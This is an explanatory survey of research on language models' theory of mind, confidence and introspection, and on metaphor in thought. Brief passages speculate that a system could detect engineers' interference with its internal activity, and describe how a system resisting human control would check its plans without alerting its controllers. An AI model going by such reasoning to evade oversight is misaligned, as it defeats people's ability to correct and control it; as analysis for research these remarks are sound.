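Sally puts a sandwich on a table and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it under the couch. When Sally comes back, she will look for it on the table, because she doesn't know that Anne moved it. Since the 1980s, psychologists have told children stories like this and asked them where the character will look. A child who knows where the sandwich is and still says "on the table" seems to be distinguishing Sally's belief from the facts, so psychologists take the answer as evidence of a theory of mind.

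Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, warn against treating the test as the ability itself. They compare the false-belief test with the mirror test, which an animal passes if it sees a red dot on its reflection's forehead and touches its own. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but this would not show that people pass in the same way.

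### Early successes and failures

In a study that first appeared in 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave false-belief tests to 11 language models. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded, controversially, that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in language models or the classic tests do not measure it.

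Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 by making small changes to the stories to remove the false belief. In one standard story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 solved the original but still answered "chocolate" in the altered version.

James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human samples on a wider range of tasks. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. Strachan and colleagues also found that adults sometimes fail altered stories. A model's failure on such a story is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a theory of mind, unless people reliably pass the same story.

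### Three readings of a pass

A model that passes may have memorised a pattern, such as "when someone leaves, name the first location". It may instead have a narrow skill, which lets it work out what a character last saw but only in stories and questions of this type. Or it may have a working theory of mind, a single account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions that it can use to predict, explain and influence what people do. Two kinds of experiment can separate these readings:

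| Experiment | Memorised pattern | Narrow skill | Working theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a detail that reverses the answer | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Move the problem to a new setting, or ask for beliefs instead of actions | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The first experiment distinguishes a memorised pattern from a narrow skill or a working theory, and the second distinguishes between the latter two. Real results are less clear-cut because a narrow skill may cover only some changes.

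### Altered stories and reasoning models

Reasoning models, which learn to write out a chain of thought before they answer, do better on altered stories. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude. All of them solved the simplest classic stories. The researchers then wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes and asked 14 questions about them. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning on and 7 with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

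The four points Claude lost with reasoning on were all for two kinds of change, which the other models also got almost entirely wrong. In one example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. The researchers' answer is that Adu will go to the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view when he returns. Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and chose the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they cannot picture the scene. Claude's remark fits a simpler explanation, that it recognised the type of story and gave the usual answer.

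Better scores on false beliefs can also hide a bias. De Haan and colleagues cite results on a reworded set of stories in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview correctly answered every false-belief question but only 36% of those in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4o scored 38.5% on the false-belief questions and 80.5% on the true-belief ones. A test needs both kinds of question because a program that always named the object's old location would get every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong.

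### What language statistics explain

If a language model reproduced everything people do on the test, exposure to language could in principle account for human performance. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* with 41 models that anyone can download. They used 192 versions of 12 stories in which an object moves, and in half of the versions the character saw it move. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the object's old and new locations as the next word.

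In 14 of the 41 models (34%), these probabilities depended reliably on what the character had seen. The models' average accuracy was 56.4% and the best was 74.5%, while guessing would give 50%. The 613 people in an earlier study averaged 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned.

Trott and colleagues then tried to predict people's answers from the models' probabilities. For every model, adding whether the character had seen the move improved the prediction, so the language statistics these models had learned explained only part of people's sensitivity to what others know. Both people and models also chose the old location more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", perhaps because writers often use "thinks" for doubtful beliefs.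 The size of this bias in people was close to the middle of the models' range, so language statistics could explain all of it. The sample left out the largest commercial models, so the study does not rule out that text alone could be enough.

### The same machinery for beliefs, photographs and code

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked inside a model to see how it passes false-belief tests. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then the truck's owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture before the truck moves, and the question is where the picture shows it. A third version uses Python code, in which `b = a.copy()` gives b its own copy of the list a, which stays the same when a changes, whereas `b = a` makes b change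 too. All three versions involve a record that may be out of date, but only in the first is that record a person's belief.

The researchers studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. They ran Qwen2.5-14B on pairs of prompts and replaced one head's output at a time with its output from the other prompt, to see which heads changed the answer. Heads in the middle layers signalled whether the record still matched the world, and later heads retrieved the old or new location. Mostly the same middle-layer heads mattered in all three versions. The researchers could also use the signal for an outdated photograph to change the model's answers about Alice. It worked slightly better than the signal from other belief stories, and the signal from code worked 75% as well. Transfer in the other directions was weaker.

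This is evidence against the explanation that the stories were memorised, since a pattern tied to such stories should not also work on Python. The result also differs from findings in people, whose right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues caution that they may have missed mechanisms used only for beliefs. Their stories were also simple, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% in an earlier study that searched for difficult ones.

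In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) asked OLMo 2 13B, one of the best of the 41 models, about the character who had moved the object and therefore knew where it was. The model's answers still shifted towards the old location when the other character had missed the move. The model seems to have detected a false belief without reliably tracking whose it was.

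### One theory or separate habits

People use the same theory of mind to predict actions from beliefs and to infer beliefs from actions. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o's answers also fit a single theory, whether or not it resembled a human one. They ran the test in November 2024 on a May 2024 version of the model.

In the first setting, Jason stands beside a box, and a basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. The researchers asked GPT-4o which container he would open in each of the 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. Its answers agreed better with a rule-based program that weighs beliefs, desires and effort than with simpler programs that ignore one or more of these.

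The second setting replaced the containers with films starting in 5 or 90 minutes, and the fruit with action and romance. Every situation with fruit had a counterpart with films, so a model that applied one theory should have given matching answers. The researchers expected correlations close to 1:

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 |
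| The beliefs | 0.78 |
| The desires | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

GPT-4o was also inconsistent within each setting. For example, suppose a model infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he likes oranges. If the researchers then describe a Jason who likes oranges and has the same beliefs, the model should predict that he walks to the basket. GPT-4o often failed this check.

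Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from a theory of mind. The evidence that the skill is narrow is strong, but their standard for a theory of mind may be too strict. An 85-minute wait is a greater burden than a 50-step walk, so a coherent reasoner might treat the two settings differently. The researchers also chose not to use people as the benchmark, and people may not be perfectly consistent either.

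### Stating a belief and acting on it

Some language models can tell that a shopper hasn't noticed the mould inside a sealed packet but don't infer, as a person would, that she will buy it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß measured this gap in three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026). One of their tests, SimpleToM, uses two-sentence stories about people who lack a piece of information. The model must say whether the person is aware of it, what the person will do next and whether that action is reasonable.

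Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about awareness correctly but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong answer to the behaviour questions, as if the shopper knew about the mould. Its overall score of 51.5% doesn't show either result.

The gap could mean that the model cannot reason from belief to action, or that it can but usually doesn't. To find out which, the researchers gave the models help. A reminder of the person's mental state raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a related question raised it further, to 69.7%. Much of the failure was therefore avoidable. But when the researchers showed the model a solved example, its accuracy rose to 66.0% on behaviour and fell from 26.2% to 14.0% on whether the action was reasonable. On another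 test, which follows mental states as they change over time, Llama scored 22.0% even when given a correct table of those states. Saxena and colleagues conclude that some of the ability is recoverable, but they don't rule out a deeper limit.

Larger models also showed a gap between answering and acting, but it had disappeared in GPT-5. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models the job of creating beliefs. To make Sally believe wrongly that a clock is in the cupboard, for example, a model could let her see it there, send her out of the room and then move it. The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions about who believed what. These are the success rates on the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs:

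| Model | Answering all the questions | Creating the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

GPT-5 was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants at creating beliefs. Its success varied more than theirs when the researchers changed the tasks' setting, for example from a hospital to a wedding, which suggests that it relied partly on the wording. The characters also always went where the model sent them, which real people might not do.

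Games give similar results. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned about their opponent to different depths. An equilibrium strategy would only break even, so a player had to predict the program's choices to win. GPT-5 scored higher than people against every program and did better as the programs became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. In a second game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as people, but GPT-4.1 did much worse until the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own. It then matched people too. Like Llama, it had an ability that it used only when prompted. But as with Cicero, a model may predict moves without representing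 beliefs.

### Recent scores

Newer models have left GPT-4o behind on most of these measures. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CoMMET*, adapted a set of picture-book tests for children that covers desires, emotions, sarcasm and moral blame as well as beliefs. A model must answer every question about a story correctly to get credit for it. On stories that can be solved from the text alone, the scores were:

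| Who took the test | Stories solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% |
| People | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 45% |

The hardest stories involve one person's belief about what another person wants. In one, Leo asks his mother for a toy car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a robot, but she doesn't hear him. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 57% of such stories from the text alone, but only 29% when Chen and colleagues added illustrations that it didn't need. People solved 25% with or without the illustrations. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released more capable models, so Claude's scores are a minimum for what current systems can do.

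A high score may still reflect a narrow skill. GPT-4o outscored people here but gave inconsistent answers about Jason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, likewise concludes that the best models match people on many tests but remain sensitive to small changes, and that models that describe mental states correctly do not always act accordingly.

### Is a pass evidence of general intelligence?

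If theory of mind means recognising what others believe, it is not sufficient for general intelligence. Llama-3.1-8B recognised almost every mental state in SimpleToM but usually failed to predict what the person would do. GPT-4 solved three quarters of Kosinski's tasks but lost more at poker than a player who always folds. Slater and colleagues wrote that even a group of systems including GPT-5 probably could not yet pursue long tasks coherently enough to do serious harm, though this ability was improving.

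Someone who thinks theory of mind is sufficient could reply that these models only imitated it. But the rule-based program that Muchovej and colleagues compared with GPT-4o meets their requirements for theory of mind. It derives actions from beliefs and desires by fixed principles, and it treats fruit and films alike. Yet it can only choose between two containers or two films. The defender could add that a real theory of mind must apply to any social situation that someone can describe. A system would then need to know about shops, marriages, lawsuits and much else, and its breadth would come as much from that knowledge as from its theory of mind.

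Passing a false-belief test could still make it more likely that a system is general. In the earlier example, 10% of systems were general and 95% of those passed. Suppose that none of the 41 models Trott and colleagues studied is general, and that the 34% that were sensitive to a character's knowledge count as passing. If other non-general systems pass at the same rate, a pass raises the probability of generality from 10% to 24%. On the picture-book stories, five of the seven models outscored people. If none of those seven is general and other non-general systems pass at that rate, a pass raises the probability only to 13%.

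These figures depend on which systems count as general. Researchers must decide that by means other than the test before they can measure how often non-general systems pass it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider large language models already general, so they would count many of the passes as correct detections.

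## Whether language models know when they are wrong

False-belief tests examine what a model can work out about other people's minds. We can easily test one part of a model's knowledge of its own mind by checking whether it is more confident when its answers are right than when they are wrong.

### Calibration and sensitivity

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its rate of correct answers, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It has metacognitive sensitivity if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates the difference with two imaginary models. Model A reports 90% confidence in every answer and gets 90% right. Model B gets 80% right, and reports 95% confidence in its right answers and 60% in its wrong ones.

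Model A is 90% confident in every answer and gets 90% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the wrong ones. Model B is 95% confident in the 80% of its answers that are right and 60% confident in the 20% that are wrong. Its average confidence of 88% makes it overconfident, but a user who discards every answer below 90% confidence keeps all of its right answers and none of its wrong ones. The usual measure of miscalibration groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. It is 0 for Model A and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 percentage points for Model B, so Model A scores better even though only Model B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

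Researchers often measure sensitivity by the area under the type-2 ROC curve. ("ROC" stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar, and "type 2" means that the judgement is about one's own answer.) Suppose a model gives five answers. Three are right, with confidence of 95%, 90% and 70%, and two are wrong, with confidence of 80% and 60%. For each possible cut-off, the hit rate is the share of right answers that reach it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that do:

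| Lowest confidence accepted | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1/3 | 0 |
| 90% | 2/3 | 0 |
| 80% | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 70% | 1 | 1/2 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 |

The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. Its height is 2/3 over the first half of the horizontal axis and 1 over the second half, so the area under it is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/6, or about 0.83. The area is also the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Here the right answer has higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs. Model A's area is 0.5, no better than chance, and Model B's is 1.

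The area depends partly on skill at the task itself, because someone who can barely see the evidence has little to base their confidence on. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) therefore compared models with an ideal observer of equal skill who uses all the available information. This comparison gives a ratio, which is 1 when the model's confidence is as informative as the ideal observer's. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks, one of which was guessing whether a sentence came from speech or writing. Every ratio was above 0.5 and below 1.

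### How informative models' confidence is

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave an early and fairly optimistic answer in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Models could also propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. This skill carried over to new kinds of question, but with poorer calibration.

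Later models have often been overconfident when asked for a number. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Three numbers accounted for at least 78% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, but only 79% of those were right. The ratings were still informative, with areas under the curve from 0.74 for the weakest model to 0.88 for GPT-5.2. Every model's ratings became more informative, relative to its skill, when the scale ran from 0 to 20. Changing the scale cannot change what a model knows, so part of the problem was how the models turned their uncertainty into numbers.

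Cacioli measured confidence without asking for it, using the probabilities that models gave to the words of their own answers. Four small models answered 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of randomness, which made 224,000 trials. Cacioli then calculated how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once one knows the model's confidence. These are the results for 5,000 trivia questions at one setting:

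| Model | Right answers | Area under the curve | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.85 | 30% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.79 | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.83 | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.76 | 15% |

Of the four models, the least accurate had the most informative confidence and the most accurate had the least informative. But if accuracy and informativeness were unrelated, four models would show a rank correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, a third of the time. On the other 3,000 questions, the two rankings were uncorrelated.

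Earlier versions of the paper reported a perfect inverse relationship. Cacioli withdrew that result after finding that the scoring program often missed a right answer inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, which made the wordier model look less accurate than it was. The corrected program still makes mistakes, so the order could change again. Accuracy is still a poor guide to how informative a model's confidence is, at least among these four models.

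The difference matters when doubtful answers can be discarded. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of each model's answers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, overtaking Gemma's, which rose from 62.7% to 80.1%.

These results also count against the idea that metacognition is sufficient for general intelligence. Llama-3-8B-Base got more than half of the trivia questions wrong, and few people would call it general. Yet its area of 0.85 is close to the 0.88 that Dai and Wang found for GPT-5.2, although the questions and the measure of confidence differed.

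### Acting on confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also act on their confidence by letting them decline questions, much as Foote and Crystal had done with rats. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option questions with no way to decline, and the researchers recorded its confidence. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, more often when its earlier confidence had been low. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

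Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence had about ten times as much effect on whether it declined a question as the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant information. This addresses the objection that the model might decline certain kinds of question without using its confidence, just as the rats might have judged only the sound.

However, GPT-4o did not make full use of its confidence when choosing which questions to answer. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an area under the curve of 0.90, but its accuracy was only 69% on the questions it chose to answer, compared with 64% when it had to answer all of them.

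To test whether confidence causes the decision, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, a model that anyone can download. They averaged its activity on questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining, subtracted its average activity on questions where that preference was weak, and used the difference to alter its activity on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they subtracted the difference to lower confidence, and on 7.0% when they added it to raise confidence. The experiment is slightly circular because the researchers chose the original questions by how strongly the model preferred answering to abstaining, so they may have altered its inclination to abstain as well as its estimate of being right.

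Models can also take the consequences of a mistake into account. Servajean and Servajean told their three models that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk if it was wrong. All three became less likely to give that answer, though nobody had told them how to adjust.

### Why some models guess so often

Models often guess when they don't know an answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to engineering, on which a model may decline to answer. The paper comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including those where the model declined. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult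 question. Some later models rarely guess. The lowest rates on Artificial Analysis's results page are 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, followed by 8% for LFM3-1.7B.

A model can have a high rate and still give few wrong answers. If it answered 79% of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on half of the rest, it would be wrong on about one question in ten overall.

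A high rate also does not show that a model cannot tell when it is guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that most tests give points for right answers but do not deduct any for wrong ones, which rewards models for attempting every question. Suppose a model correctly estimates that its best answer has a 25% chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0, guessing scores 0.25 points on average, while declining scores 0. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, guessing scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average, and the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Training a model under the first rule teaches it to guess, even if it can identify which of its answers are probably wrong.

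GPT-4o's behaviour supports this explanation, because its guessing rate changed while its knowledge stayed the same. When it could not abstain, it guessed whenever it did not know the answer. When Kumaran and colleagues let it abstain and advised caution, it answered 13.4% of the questions wrongly and abstained on 56.6%, a guessing rate of 19% by the firm's formula.

A low rate can be equally misleading. LFM3-1.7B is a very small model, and so is MiniCPM5-1B, which had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results page. A program that declined every question would score 0%. The rate combines a model's sensitivity with its willingness to answer. To separate the two, researchers would need to record the model's confidence or vary the penalty for mistakes.

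A model's willingness to answer also affects how capable it appears. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on the firm's general intelligence index, 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and attributes the gains to less hallucination and better performance on agentic tasks.

### Injected thoughts

A model could use its confidence well without representing its own thinking, just as a simple program can print "I am unsure" whenever a number falls below a threshold. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for something closer to introspection by planting concepts in models made by Anthropic, where Lindsey works.

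Lindsey represented "all caps", for example, by recording a model's internal activity on text in capitals and subtracting its activity on ordinary text. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activity and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it had detected an injected thought, apparently related to loudness or shouting. It reported the thought before it wrote anything about loudness, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time.

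In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident, but said it was intentional when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity. This suggests that Claude checked that activity rather than only rereading the text. But it also claimed an intention that Lindsey had planted, much like the people in Carruthers's evidence who sincerely report motives they did not have.

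Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and does not claim to have shown directly that the models represent their own states. Later experiments suggest that models may notice only that something is odd. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced the effect in large open models and found that the models could often detect an injection without identifying it. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

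In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed Lindsey's test often classified these trials as injections too. When they offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models still could not reliably tell manipulated text from an injection. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models, and they accept that training might teach a model the distinction.

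*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how the detection works in Gemma 3 27B. Some internal features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In another open model, the ability to tell the difference appeared during training on pairs of better and worse responses. Training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's activity that makes it refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%.

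The mechanism is therefore more than a tendency to say yes, but an alarm that responds to many kinds of disturbance still fits Singh and colleagues' interpretation. Such an alarm could be useful to an AGI in the control sense. If engineers tried to control a system by altering its internal activity, the system could respond to the interference without knowing exactly what they had changed. Detecting an ordinary mistake in its own reasoning is a different problem, because such a mistake can occur without anything unusual happening inside the model.

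### The case for self-monitoring

In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues come close to arguing that metacognition is necessary. Some problems have no exact solution because the values at stake have no common scale, the situation is unprecedented or the calculation would take too long. People handle these problems with rules of thumb, stories and formal methods, which often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". They must therefore gather the information each strategy needs, choose between strategies and check that the result makes sense. Johnson and colleagues regard this as metacognition and call it "necessary to decide among the solutions". In one of their examples, a leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague because she realises that he knows more about the patient's history.

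However, a system could choose a strategy without assessing its own thinking. It might have learned from millions of cases which strategy suits which situation, or it might follow a rule such as "always ask whoever has seen the patient most". Johnson and colleagues partly concede this when they warn that a model trained only on outcomes would often copy a wise person's decisions without being wise. They expect metacognition to make a system more reliable in unfamiliar situations, where copied decisions may no longer fit. Representing beliefs gives the same advantage in Werewolf when a Jester joins the game. This advantage makes metacognition useful but doesn't prove that it is necessary.

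Reasoning models provide more practical evidence, since they often write "wait" in the middle of a solution and then rework a step. Whatever a model has written becomes part of its input, so writing down a doubt can change what it writes next. Such reflection often raises accuracy, but Liu and colleagues also cite work in which reasoning models reinforced their own errors by reflecting on them.

Metacognitive sensitivity, or how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, helps to explain why the results vary. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, reworks any answer it flags as doubtful, and gets half of the reworked answers right. If it flags 14 of its 20 wrong answers and 4 of its 80 right ones, it keeps 76 right answers and gets 9 of the 18 reworked ones right, for a total of 85. If it flags a fifth of its answers regardless of whether they are right,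 it keeps 64 right answers and gets 10 of the 20 reworked ones right, for a total of 74, which is lower than its original score.

Some of this checking may not involve self-knowledge. A model that calculates 17 × 24 = 408 can check the result by dividing 408 by 24, and both steps are arithmetic. This counts as monitoring for an engineer, who needs the check to catch errors, but it doesn't require the model to represent anything about its own reasoning.

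### Letting something else do the checking

A system can also use an external checker. For example, a model can write a proof in Lean, a language whose checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The program would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign, even if the model had not detected the error. It does not check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so a person or another program has to check that separately.

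With a reliable checker, a model can succeed without any metacognitive sensitivity. Suppose it finds a correct proof once in 20 attempts and is equally confident in all of them. In 60 independent attempts, it has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>) of producing at least one correct proof, which the checker will identify. Without the checker, the user would have no way to choose among the 60 proofs.

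Someone who thinks metacognition is necessary could reply that the model and the checker form one system, which monitors its own work. That is correct if metacognition includes any process that tests an output and acts on the result, but then requiring metacognition puts very little constraint on how an AGI must think. If metacognition means assessing one's own reasoning, the checker does not have it, because it examines the proof without any information about how the model found it.

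Outside checking works best when a right answer is easy to recognise. Johnson and colleagues distinguish checking one's reasoning on well-defined tasks from the metacognition they consider most important, which weighs different points of view on problems without a clear right answer. No program can verify advice to a family quarrelling about money, for example. The system could ask several people for a second opinion every time. That requires no self-knowledge from the system, but it is slow and expensive, and the people would have to monitor their own judgement. An AGI in the breadth sense would face many such problems, so knowing when to ask would save it a great deal of effort.

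A system resisting human control would have fewer outside ways to check its work. It could still run a proof checker, but it couldn't ask its controllers whether its plan had a flaw, and testing the plan on them might alert them. Unless it could consult other people or AI systems, it would have to find many of its mistakes itself.

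## Metaphor in human thought, language models and machine mathematics

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that metaphor is primarily a matter of thought and only secondarily of language. On their view, people understand abstract things such as time and argument by borrowing the structure of bodily experiences such as moving, seeing and handling objects. For example, a child sees the water level rise as someone fills a glass, and an adult says that prices rise although nothing moves upwards. *Metacognition, metaphor and AGI* credits this work as a significant influence. If Lakoff and Johnson are right, a machine without a body might seem to lack the basis for abstract thought.

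### One metaphor, item by item

People "start from" assumptions, "follow" an argument, "get lost" in it and "arrive at" a conclusion. According to Lakoff and Johnson, such phrases come from a single mapping between journeys and arguments:

| Journey | Argument |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Assumptions |
| Stretch of road | Step of reasoning |
| Destination | Conclusion |
| Guide and follower | Speaker and listener |
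| Wrong turning | Mistake in reasoning |
| Walking in a circle | Assuming what one set out to prove |

The mapping also supports some inferences. Travellers who take a wrong turning should go back to the last place they recognised, and people who disagree about an argument can go back to the last step they all accept. Other inferences fail, because travellers who reach the right town by the wrong road have still arrived, but an argument that reaches a true conclusion through a mistake does not prove it.

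Speakers often extend a metaphor beyond its usual mapping. Barnden's *Metaphor, Fiction and Thought* discusses a newspaper's remark that managers were getting cricks in their necks from talking up to their superiors and down to their subordinates. The usual mapping treats power as height and doesn't cover necks. On Barnden's account, the reader imagines managers whose necks really hurt, infers that they would find the conversations unpleasant and hard to continue, and applies only the unpleasantness and difficulty to the real managers. Barnden has implemented part of this account in a program, ATT-Meta, which draws inferences inside an imagined scene and uses explicit rules to convert some of them into conclusions about the real situation. The program is obviously not general, so this kind of metaphorical reasoning is not sufficient for general intelligence. Someone who thinks metaphor is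 sufficient could reply that a person gave ATT-Meta its mappings and that it cannot discover new ones.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, tested whether a metaphor changes what people conclude. They first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal virus or wild beast in a city. Everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and prevent its spread, and everyone who imagined a beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it. They then gave 485 students a report on crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a beast "preying on" the city and half that it was a virus "infecting" it. Both versions gave the same crime statistics. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest proposed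 social reforms, such as better schools.

Four further experiments with other participants varied the wording and the task. In the last two, participants chose which issue to investigate instead of proposing a solution:

| Use of the word "beast" or "virus" | Enforcement, beast group | Enforcement, virus group |
|---|---|---|
| In the report's first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| In a synonym task before a report without the word | 64% | 65% |
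| In the first sentence, then choosing an issue | 40% | 22% |
| In the last sentence, then choosing an issue | 31% | 36% |

The synonym task shows that thinking of beasts is not enough to make people think of cages. The word had an effect only when it described crime and appeared early. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that the metaphor gives readers a structure for interpreting what comes next. The report in these four experiments left much open to interpretation. For example, it said that the city's "defense systems" had weakened, which could refer to walls or to an immune system. Few participants noticed the influence. In the first experiment, only 3% identified the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most of the others pointed to the statistics.

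The effect in these data is real but limited. If the metaphor pushed no one in the opposite direction, it changed about 18% of answers in the first experiment. The size of the effect depends on how researchers classify the answers. In the second experiment, nearly a third of participants suggested only more police, which could mean punishment or prevention. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified these answers by what each participant thought police were for, the gap between the groups grew from 17 to 22 percentage points.

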